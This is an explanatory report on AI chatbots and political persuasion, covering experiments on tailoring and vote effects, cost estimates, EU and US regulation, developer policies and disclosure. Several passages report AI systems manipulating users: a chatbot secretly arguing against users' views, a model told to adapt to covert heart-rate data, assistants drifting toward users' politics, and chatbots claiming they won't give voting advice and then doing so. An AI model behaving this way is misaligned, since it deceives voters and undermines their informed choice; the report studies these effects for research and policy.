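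Differences in emphasis can matter even when every statement is true. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people read about historical events in Wikipedia entries or GPT-4o summaries, some of which had a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were accurate, but they could influence readers' political opinions. Those slants were probably much stronger than the average effect of ChatGPT's memory, so the experiment doesn't show that a shift of 0.1 points matters.

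A researcher on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections suggested a compromise to Fortune (2025). An assistant could start with a fairly generic answer, which would give the retiree and the renter the same initial facts, and then let each user's follow-up questions shape the rest.

A long experiment could show whether confirmation or divergence matters more. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to keep an assistant's memory on or off for several months before an election, then measure their opinions, how confident they are, and whether they know the main facts on each side. If memory made people more confident without changing what they knew, confirmation would be the main harm. If Democrats and Republicans learned increasingly different facts, divergence would be the bigger problem, even if nobody changed their vote. A third group should get its political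 information without chatbots, since an assistant with a slight slant may still be more balanced than the news its users would otherwise read.

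## Whether effects found in experiments carry over to elections

Suppose a campaign texts the young renter in the fuel-tax example about the $40 he would gain. To win his vote, the campaign needs him to reply, stay in the conversation long enough to hear the argument, change his view, keep the new view while the other side argues back, and then vote. Most experiments on tailoring pay people to reply and hear the argument, then measure a few minutes later whether their views have changed.

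The losses at each step compound. If half of the voters who reached each of five steps got through it, only about 3 percent would get through all five. Any gain from tailoring shrinks in the same way, unless tailoring also helps at a step missing from the experiments, such as getting people to reply.

### Getting voters to reply

In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, whose chatbot experiments are described above, points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it. Simon likewise thinks it is easy for an AI to win an argument but hard for it to get someone's attention.

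In the 2026 US midterms, only some campaigns' chatbots tried to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat mentioned earlier, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel listened to.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one midterm campaign, 1.7 percent of the voters who got AI texts replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Wisconsin's assistant got replies from about 0.9 percent. The 5 to 10 percent quoted earlier came from a company that sells AI texting, which has a reason to mention its better results. At a 1.7 percent reply rate, a million texts would bring 17,000 replies and perhaps 2,500 conversations of an hour or more.

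Online ads don't seem to draw a larger share of people into conversation. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran a Meta ad that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (again about 0.9 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues used such figures to compare chatbots with ordinary campaign ads. They first measured how persuasive each was among people who had agreed to pay attention. In an experiment with 5,198 Americans, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained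 five weeks later. A second experiment, with 30- to 60-second campaign ads, a newer Claude model and two more issues, also found no advantage for the chatbot.

The cost per vote is then the price of one view or conversation divided by the lasting effect:

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
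| Chatbot, through a Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The published version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, as Simon reports. Chatbots look cheaper in these figures because Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed, as the third column shows, that an ad keeps only 1 percent of its experimental effect in real life while a chatbot keeps all of it.

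The assumption that ads keep 1 percent of their experimental effect comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals. It was the lowest answer, and the median was 14 percent. The lowest was chosen because field studies often find that campaigns barely persuade anyone, and because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median answer, an ad would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and a vote would cost about $7. Chatbots cost less per vote than ads only if ads keep less than about 1 to 2 percent of their experimental effect.

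The assumption about chatbots is also generous. Chen, Kalla and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid participants did. The researchers also counted support for a tuition policy as a vote. The estimate of $48 to $75 is therefore better read as favorable to chatbots than as evidence that campaigns would save money by switching to them.

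Older methods are also easier to scale up. YouTube estimated that a month of ads could reach 42 million people, and an effect of 0.05 percentage points on that audience would yield 21,000 votes. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, so a campaign that talked to every one of them would gain 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million people, about half of all US adults, would yield an estimated 57,000 votes.

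That last figure is larger than YouTube's, but achieving it requires reaching three times as many people. Per person reached, the two methods are almost equal, even with an assumption that strongly favors the chatbot. And the Meta ads came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign.

### Voters in three elections

The cost study measured opinions on policies, while Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) came closer to an actual vote in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Around the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they had people talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment of over 2,000 participants, the AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference, according to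 *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute.

Preferences can shift without changing a vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows the results for the United States and Canada, in percentage points:

| The AI argued for | More likely to choose that candidate than people whose AI argued for the rival | Change from before the conversation to after it |
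|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Poilievre | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The middle column combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing sides. The last column, where the effects are smaller, is a better guide to what a campaign's own chatbot would achieve. In Poland, the gaps between the opposing groups were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. The American effects may be smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump.

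The chatbots used what participants had said about their preferences. In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues instructed the AI to treat supporters of its candidate differently from other participants. It mostly changed the preferences of opponents, while supporters became more likely to say they would vote. On a 0–100 scale of voting likelihood, Harris supporters rose 2.4 points after talking with the pro-Harris AI, and Trump supporters rose 2.6 after talking with the pro-Trump one. But the AI had every participant's stated preference, so the American results can't show how much that information contributed.

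In the Polish experiment, one version of the AI didn't personalize its arguments, so it can be compared with the usual version. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between versions in how people said they would vote. But the comparison is imprecise, because the usual version's effect for Trzaskowski had an interval from 4.5 to 14.4 points. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

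The turnout results are weak evidence that tailoring gets people to the polls, although they look more favorable to it at first. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the usual version raised stated voting likelihood by 4.4 points, and the version without personalization did 5.2 points worse. Two other versions, one that avoided facts and one that avoided specifics, also did 3.6 and 6.0 points worse. Since three quite different changes all seemed to hurt by similar amounts, the group that got the usual version, with which all three were compared, may have scored high by chance. Nawrocki's supporters also didn't show the pattern.

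All of these participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). A warning might make people more resistant, but the participants also listened because they had agreed to take part, and voters may not give a campaign's chatbot the same attention.

### Newer models against campaign ads

Newer models persuade better than those in the cost study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The models raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short advocacy video. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video.

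The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because a fault made the ad appear as a blank page. The researchers instead took the ad's effect from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The tuition comparison doesn't have this problem and shows a clear advantage for the chatbots.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The exact gaps are uncertain, but Claude ranked first and Grok ranked at or near the bottom on both issues in both experiments. The 7-point gap between Claude and Grok is far larger than the 0.43 points that profiles added in the Levers study, so a campaign's choice of model probably matters more than using its voter file to tailor messages.

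Instructing the chatbots to use information, which had worked so well in the Levers study, made no difference overall. It slightly increased the effects of Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0. Chen, Kalla and Le also rated thousands of conversations for ten strategies. Opinions moved most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their representative. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the user has already been persuaded. Still, a campaign can't assume that using more facts is the best strategy for every model.

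If the newer models' effects lasted as well as the older models' did, their advantage on tuition would cut the cost of a vote through an ordinary Meta ad from $74 to about $49. The researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation, so nobody knows how well the newer models' effects last. Better arguments also have no effect on the 99 percent of people who scroll past the ad.

### Keeping the new view while the other side answers

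The effects of persuasion may fade before election day. In the first cost experiment, support for in-state tuition lost more than half of its gain within five weeks, much as opinions did in the Levers study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that the effect of the teacher's video faded at about the same rate as that of the chatbot conversation, so the fading seems to be common to persuasion in general rather than specific to AI.

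A campaign can reduce this loss by texting people in the last few days before the election, but its opponents can do the same. In these election and policy experiments, each participant heard from a chatbot on only one side. Real voters also see ads, talk to their families and may get texts from both campaigns. Costello and colleagues found that a second conversation could undo the effect of an earlier one that promoted a conspiracy theory, which suggests that competing chatbots would cancel much of each other's influence.

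If both campaigns use equally good chatbots, neither gains much over the other. The campaign that reaches more people would have the advantage, and tailoring would help a campaign only if it tailored better than its opponent.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act seem to require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had LLMs ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant opened the petition page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind it. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

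The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers' review of earlier experiments suggests that these effects are as large as, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing or direct messages.

The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, these correlations are very imprecise, and the second could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The ranking of strategies is more informative, because giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but came last for signatures,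 at 16.2 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while signatures rose mostly among those who had. Lin and colleagues saw the same split, with preferences changing mostly among opponents and mobilization occurring mostly among supporters.

Almost all the evidence that tailoring adds little comes from measures of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparisons between personalized and generic messages might come out differently if researchers measured what people do. Their own experiments didn't vary the user's profile. The closest they came to tailoring was a chatbot that could choose among all the strategies during the conversation. It raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy. With about 1,000 people per strategy, that gap could easily be due to chance.

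Signing a petition on a website that is already open takes much less effort than voting, and the participants were being paid for their time. The experiments show that a chatbot can get people to act on their agreement immediately, but not that it can get them to go to a polling station three weeks later.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An election campaign might also try to influence people through a chatbot they already use for other things. The user starts the conversation, so the campaign doesn't need to get people to reply. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups.

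One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but finished with a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation of open argument moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make its users listen to a political argument.

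The effect may have been small because the subject seldom came up, or because arguments that a chatbot slips into other conversations persuade less than open ones. If the first explanation is right, covert persuasion might work better on a subject people ask about often, such as the candidates in the last weeks before an election. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for the second. In its experiments, LLMs persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. That is reassuring about any slight slant in ordinary assistants, but less so about an assistant whose operator has told it to argue for a side.

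The field experiment provides little evidence about tailoring. The covert chatbot used one fact about each person, their view of the policy, to decide which side to argue. Velez and colleagues did not test a covert chatbot that argued the same side to everyone, or one that adapted its case to the user's age, job or fears. But the result limits how much tailoring could matter in a setting like this one. If a profile adds 5 percent to a chatbot's effect, as in the Levers study, it would raise a 1-point effect by 0.05 points. To make a real difference here, tailoring would have to help the chatbot bring up politics without annoying the user, which is a different skill from choosing the right argument.

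### From 10,000 conversations to votes

These results make it possible to estimate how many votes a chatbot might win. Suppose a campaign holds 10,000 conversations, about as many people as replied to Wisconsin's assistant. The formula is

votes gained = conversations × effect on vote choice × share of the effect that lasts × share of people who vote

The middle column below uses an effect of 2 points, close to what Lin and colleagues found for Harris, and the one-month persistence from the Levers study. The 60 percent turnout is an assumption. The last column is about as favorable as the evidence allows. It uses the largest Canadian effect and assumes that the conversations happen just before the election and that everyone votes.

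| Step | Typical US case | Very favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Effect on vote choice | 2 pp | 7 pp |
| Share that lasts | 40% | 100% |
| Share who vote | 60% | 100% |
| Votes gained | 48 | 700 |
| Extra votes if tailoring adds 5% | 2 | 35 |

Both columns are calculated as if everyone who replies has a conversation as long as those in the experiments and the other side doesn't respond. Most real conversations are shorter, so even 48 is probably too high for a campaign by text message. On the other hand, a voter who switches from one major candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes.

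George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In the very favorable case, 10,000 conversations could have changed that result. In the typical case, a campaign would need about 112,000 conversations to gain 537 votes, and about 2.2 million to gain that many from tailoring alone. If 1.7 percent of people replied to its texts, the campaign would have to text more than 130 million people to have those 2.2 million conversations.

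The 5 percent gain is only what a profile adds once a conversation has started. A campaign could also use the profile to tailor its first text. If that raised the reply rate from 1.7 to 2.0 percent, the campaign would have 18 percent more conversations, a gain over three times as large as the one from tailoring the arguments. Experiments that pay people to take part can't measure the effect on replies, so they may be missing the most useful thing a campaign could do with a voter file.

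### Missing persuasion, or persuasion too small to see

Tadepalli argues that if AI were so persuasive, its effects would be visible by now, and that they aren't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

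This comparison can rule out only a very large effect. Polls miss for many reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out, and a benefit of a few tenths of a point would be undetectable within a four-point error. The experiments that show AI beating human persuaders also tested conversations, while most of the money went to other things, such as ads made with AI.

Tadepalli also looks at foreign influence operations, in which governments or their helpers secretly try to sway opinion in other countries. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. In the first report, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. None scored above 2, meaning none gained a real audience. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

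These reports are better evidence than the polls, because they describe what the operators tried and how few people responded. But they include only operations that OpenAI caught. An operation that looked like ordinary conversation, or ran on an open model on the operator's own computers, would be less likely to appear. In another case Tadepalli cites, the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell to China. This finding shows that such campaigns exist, but not whether they changed anyone's mind.

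A real effect could be very hard to detect in an election. Suppose a campaign randomly leaves some voters off its texting list and later asks everyone how they voted. If 1.7 percent of the people it texts reply to the chatbot, and the chatbot moves them by 2 points, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.034 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the tailoring experiment, and with voters evenly split between two candidates, researchers would need about 34 million people in each group to detect it. No campaign could run a test that large, so the lack of visible effects is to be expected whether chatbots move 2 percent of the people they talk to or none.

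An effect too small to detect is also too small to decide many elections. The difficulty of detecting persuasion can therefore be used to defend the claim that chatbots persuade the people who talk to them, but not the claim that they are already changing election results. This reasoning is weaker for a very close race or a chatbot that millions of people already use.

A campaign could test this better by randomly giving the people who reply either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one, such as one about how to find their polling place. Because the comparison includes only people who replied, those who don't reply can't dilute the effect, and about 9,800 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points. A texting campaign the size of Wisconsin's could find enough people for both groups if 1.7 percent of people replied and nearly all of them answered a survey afterwards.

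Measuring the effect of tailoring with the same design would be hard. If a profile adds 5 percent to an effect of 2 points, the difference is 0.1 points, and researchers would need about 3.9 million repliers in each group to detect it. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce that number, but probably not enough for any campaign to reach it. Campaigns could much more easily test whether a tailored first text gets more replies, because they can count the replies themselves. Distinguishing a reply rate of 2.0 percent from one of 1.7 percent would take only about 32,000 texts of each kind.

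## Whether bans, disclosure or user control would limit the harm

A government that wants to protect the retired woman in the fuel-tax example could forbid the campaign to use her profile, require the campaign to tell her when it does, or let her turn off the tailoring. The European Union has tried parts of all three. The United States has done much less, partly because of its constitution, and leaves a good deal to the AI companies' own rules.

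### The EU's limits on profiling voters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900*, which has applied since 10 October 2025, lets campaigns use personal data to target online political ads only under three conditions. The campaign must have collected the data from the person it concerns. That person must have given explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. And the campaign may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions.

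Few of the profiles that campaigns and researchers work with would meet these conditions. Voter files compiled from public records and browsing histories bought from data brokers fail the first. Of the ten attributes Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4, at least four (ethnicity, religion, party and ideology) are off limits even with consent. A campaign that uses non-sensitive data to sort people by political belief is still profiling with sensitive data, even if its guesses are wrong. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

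The regulation's preamble gives several reasons for the limits, including that campaigns can use personal data to find people's vulnerabilities and reach them when they are most receptive, and that selective messages fragment public debate. These reasons hold even if tailoring adds little persuasion. But the limits would do almost nothing to make chatbots less persuasive. Going by the Levers study, a perfectly enforced ban on profiles would leave about 95 percent of a chatbot's effect.

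### Whether a chatbot conversation counts as advertising

The limits apply only to political advertising, but the legal definition goes beyond paid ads and may include chats that a voter wouldn't think of as ads. It covers messages that people normally send for pay, as part of an ad campaign or "through in-house activities". The message must also come from a political actor or be "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law. The table applies this definition to chatbots. The regulation doesn't address these cases, so the answers are inferences from its wording.

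| Situation | Political advertising? | Labels and public archive | Limits on profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party pays a firm to run a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if online |
| A party's staff run a chatbot on its website | Yes | No | Yes |
| A party pays to place a message in an assistant's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant leans toward the politics it infers in a user | Probably not | No | No |

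The second row follows from the regulation's preamble, which places in-house activities only under the chapter on targeting. The civil liberties group Liberties (2025) also understood the regulation to cover unpaid posts by a party's own employees. The third row may soon matter more because OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertising in ChatGPT. Goutbeek (2026) calls that decision a turning point for Europe, where more than 100 million people use the assistant.

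The last row shows the largest gap. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that a message from someone other than a political actor counts as political advertising only if it is both liable and designed to influence a vote. A sycophantic answer might influence a vote, but nobody designed it for that purpose.

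It is unclear from the regulation's wording whether its targeting rules cover even a campaign's own chatbot. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an ad only to particular people, or to exclude them. That describes choosing who sees an ad, but a chatbot on a party's website talks to any visitor and uses the data to choose what to say. One could argue that each reply is an ad addressed to one person. According to the preamble, targeting usually involves tailored content, but this doesn't settle the question. The definitions also don't make clear whether a text message counts as online. Bressanelli and Bernardi write that EU data-protection authorities were still preparing guidelines on the targeting rules in May 2026.

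A strict reading of the rule could also block the kind of tailoring that helps voters most. Suppose the retiree tells a party's chatbot that she has a heart condition and asks about the hospital bus. An answer that takes her condition into account might count as profiling with health data.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

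A campaign chatbot that claims to come from a farming family is using a deceptive technique. To prove a breach of Article 5, a regulator would also have to show that the lie distorted voters' decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. This would be hard when the average effect is a few points and nobody can tell which voters the chatbot swayed. It is also unclear whether a changed vote is a significant harm to anyone. Article 5 therefore probably applies only to extreme cases.

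The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers or users intend them to influence an election or how people vote. Bressanelli and Bernardi note an exception for tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organizing a campaign. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers must assess risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, after France's presidential election that spring. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may not count as high-risk anyway, since it isn't intended to influence votes.

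### What happened when bans took effect

Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU before the 2024 regulation began to apply. Google complained that the regulation's definition was too broad for it to identify political ads reliably at scale. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that national parties spent about €9 million on more than 30,000 Facebook and Instagram ads for the 2024 European elections. Parties now have to reach those voters in other ways. They could have their own staff run a chatbot, and they would have no duty to label or archive what it writes.

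There are signs that the rules have made some campaigning harder to see. Resendiz-Eyler argues in *How Political Advertising Is Adapting Ahead of Hungary's 2026 Elections* that online political advertising in Hungary became less transparent and harder to track. Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* reports that researchers found gaps in how platforms enforced their own bans. These observations are early, and neither source gives evidence that voters ended up worse informed.

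In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from giving voting advice (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). Some evidence supports such a ban. Before the 2025 Dutch election, the national data-protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. Erikson still thinks Brazil went too far, because chatbots can explain politics at a voter's own level, while traditional voting-advice tools mostly attract people who are already educated and interested. A narrower rule could stop chatbots from recommending a party but let them explain what each party proposes.

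### Free speech in the United States

The United States has no general federal law against tailoring political messages with personal data, and courts might well strike down such a law. The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. A law that restricts such speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed. Drug companies had used the records to tailor their sales pitches. If companies may tailor a sales pitch this way, a campaign has an even stronger claim to tailor a political argument. But the Court objected partly because Vermont had singled out marketing while allowing many other uses of the same records. A general privacy law that limited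 nearly everyone's use of the data would have a better chance of being upheld.

Disclosure rules are also easier to defend in court than bans. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate campaign spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, requirements that ads identify who is behind them. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use a bot online to influence a vote while deceiving voters about whether it is a bot. The law would cover a chatbot that claims to be a human volunteer, but not one that says it is a machine and keeps its profile of the voter secret.

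Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, points out that the Canada Elections Act doesn't yet cover persuasion by chatbots, and proposes applying campaign-finance rules to paid chatbot distribution.

### Company rules and open models

The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so developers can forbid what an American government can't. Their policies differ a good deal. The versions below are from 2024 and 2025, and companies revise them often:

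| Developer | Policy | On political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Forbids political campaigning and lobbying |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Forbids targeting voters and deceptive political uses, but no longer all campaign content |
| Google | December 2024 | Forbids deceptive claims about democratic processes, but has no specific rule on targeted persuasion |
| Meta, for Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Forbids disinformation and unlawful use of sensitive data, but has no specific rule on campaigning |

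OpenAI's rule is the broadest, and Anthropic's deals most directly with tailoring. Under Google's and Meta's rules, a campaign could apparently send the retiree a truthful message that omits her $60 loss if it obtained her data lawfully.

A written rule doesn't mean the model will refuse. In 2023, OpenAI prohibited campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. That August, *The Washington Post* asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump, and ChatGPT wrote one. Newer models may behave differently, but Erikson found in 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude often say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

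Companies can also enforce their rules by closing accounts, but outsiders can't see how often they miss a violation. A campaign's request for help with a tailored message may look much like a student's request for an example of one. Erikson therefore proposes independent audits of the companies' election policies and the advice their chatbots give. Few voters would read an audit, but journalists would, as they did with the Dutch findings.

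None of these measures stops someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. That person can run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see the conversations or cut off access. Hackenburg and colleagues took a Llama model that can run on a laptop and made it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so strict rules at OpenAI and Anthropic would mainly restrain campaigns that want to keep their accounts with those companies.

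### Warning people about tailoring

Disclosure rules leave tailoring legal and rely on people to take it into account. In the EU, labels on paid political ads must name the sponsor and state whether the ad was targeted. Voters must also be able to find out what kinds of data the campaign used and whether it used AI to target the ad. The AI Act's transparency rules, which the law firm Cobalt notes have applied since 2 August 2026, generally require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

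Supporters of disclosure hope that voters will be less swayed by a message if they know it was tailored to them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested this with British political ads from Facebook. They showed 15 ads to each participant, all of whom were either high or low in openness to experience. Ten of the ads matched the participant's personality, and five of those ten came with a popup. In the later studies, the popup warned that the ad seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting. Participants rated how persuasive each ad was from 1 to 5.

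| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching ads | How much the warning reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and barely (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect in any of the studies, because they treated any effect below 0.126 points as practically zero. That threshold is too high, because matching itself was worth only about 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could remove more than half of that advantage and still count as having no meaningful effect. The warning seems to have helped a little, removing about a quarter of the advantage when the three studies are averaged with more weight on the more precise ones.

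Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them. Participants also knew that the personality information came from surveys they had filled in, which may have bothered them less than secret tracking would. Like Simchon and colleagues' earlier work, the study measured ratings, not opinions, and compared matching ads with mismatched ones rather than with good generic ones. The warning also gave people nothing to check, just as telling the retiree that a message suits her personality doesn't help her find the missing $60.

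### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* measured both ratings and opinions. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt to it without saying so. The researchers told participants about the sensing after the second conversation.

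Before disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Afterwards, ratings fell overall, and the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. But across all four conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale with sensing than without it, and there was no evidence that disclosure reduced this effect.

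The study can't establish that disclosure makes people think less of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Disclosure always came at the midpoint, so ratings may have dropped partly because people were tired or had got used to the task. With only 24 participants, the researchers could also have missed a large reduction in how far opinions moved.

The effect of sensing itself is just as uncertain. The 0.57-point effect equals about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, but the interval runs from 1 to 18. The chatbot also had different instructions and asked fewer questions when sensing was on, so the body data may not have caused the effect. Still, one participant's experience shows a limit of simple notices, because even after learning about the sensing, this person "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

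The paper recommends a visible sign whenever such data is in use and a log of what the model received that outsiders can check. If a campaign had to publish a similar record, with its chatbot's system prompt and the types of data it added, a journalist could test the chatbot with different invented voter profiles and compare the promises it makes, without reading anyone's private conversation. Disclosure to journalists and opponents may therefore do more good than a popup that each voter has to interpret alone.

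### Letting users decide

User control goes further than disclosure, because people can act on what they learn. The simplest control is a switch that turns personalization off. In the Princeton audit, turning off ChatGPT's memory removed a small slant toward the user's own party, though the assistant could often still see a name and rough location. *Sensed but Not Told* adds that a switch should remove both the data and the instructions to adapt to it, and that people who use the switch should keep access to the service. A visible profile, like the dashboard described earlier, would also let users correct wrong guesses about them.

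*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* proposes that assistants stop guessing users' politics and let them state a perspective openly. Its author, who discloses consulting income from Meta, built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer to a political question. The user can then ask for an answer from a particular point of view, such as libertarian or MAGA. Other versions would show two perspectives side by side or have users choose one before they start.

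The main argument for letting users choose a chatbot's political perspective is that a model trying to infer what they want will drift toward agreeing with them, whereas users at least know about a perspective they chose. In the author's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans each leaned toward answers from their own side but liked neutral answers best. The approach also fits recent guidance from the Trump administration that developers should not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

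One objection to letting users choose a chatbot's slant is that they will choose their own side and stay there. The essay raises this risk of echo chambers for the version in which users choose in advance, and evidence from existing models strengthens the worry. The models' answers changed dramatically when Törnberg and Schimmel's simulated users called themselves conservative Republicans, while ChatGPT's memory only slightly changed its answers to real users. An openly chosen slant could therefore divide people more than the hidden one it replaces.

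Giving the neutral answer first, or showing two perspectives together, would reduce this risk. Both take more of the user's time, and somebody has to write the perspectives without caricaturing them. The essay suggests asking political groups to help. It reports no trial of the prototype and leaves companies to study whether people would end up better informed. A saved perspective would also record the user's political opinions, the kind of data the EU tries to keep away from campaigns.

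User control has little effect on a campaign's own chatbot. A voter can turn off ChatGPT's memory, but she can't stop a campaign from using the party's voter file unless the law gives her that right.

### Which remedy suits which harm

| Harm | Most promising remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign uses data the voter never agreed to share | Ban on profiling without consent | Barely reduces persuasion |
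| A chatbot pretends to be human or invents a background | Ban on deception, with a duty to identify itself as AI | Hard to enforce on open models |
| A campaign makes conflicting promises in private | Disclosure to journalists and opponents | Someone has to do the checking |
| An assistant drifts toward the user's politics | Neutral answers by default, with user control | Users may choose a stronger slant |
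| A chatbot persuades with false claims | Accuracy rules, tested by outside audits | Selective truths can still mislead |

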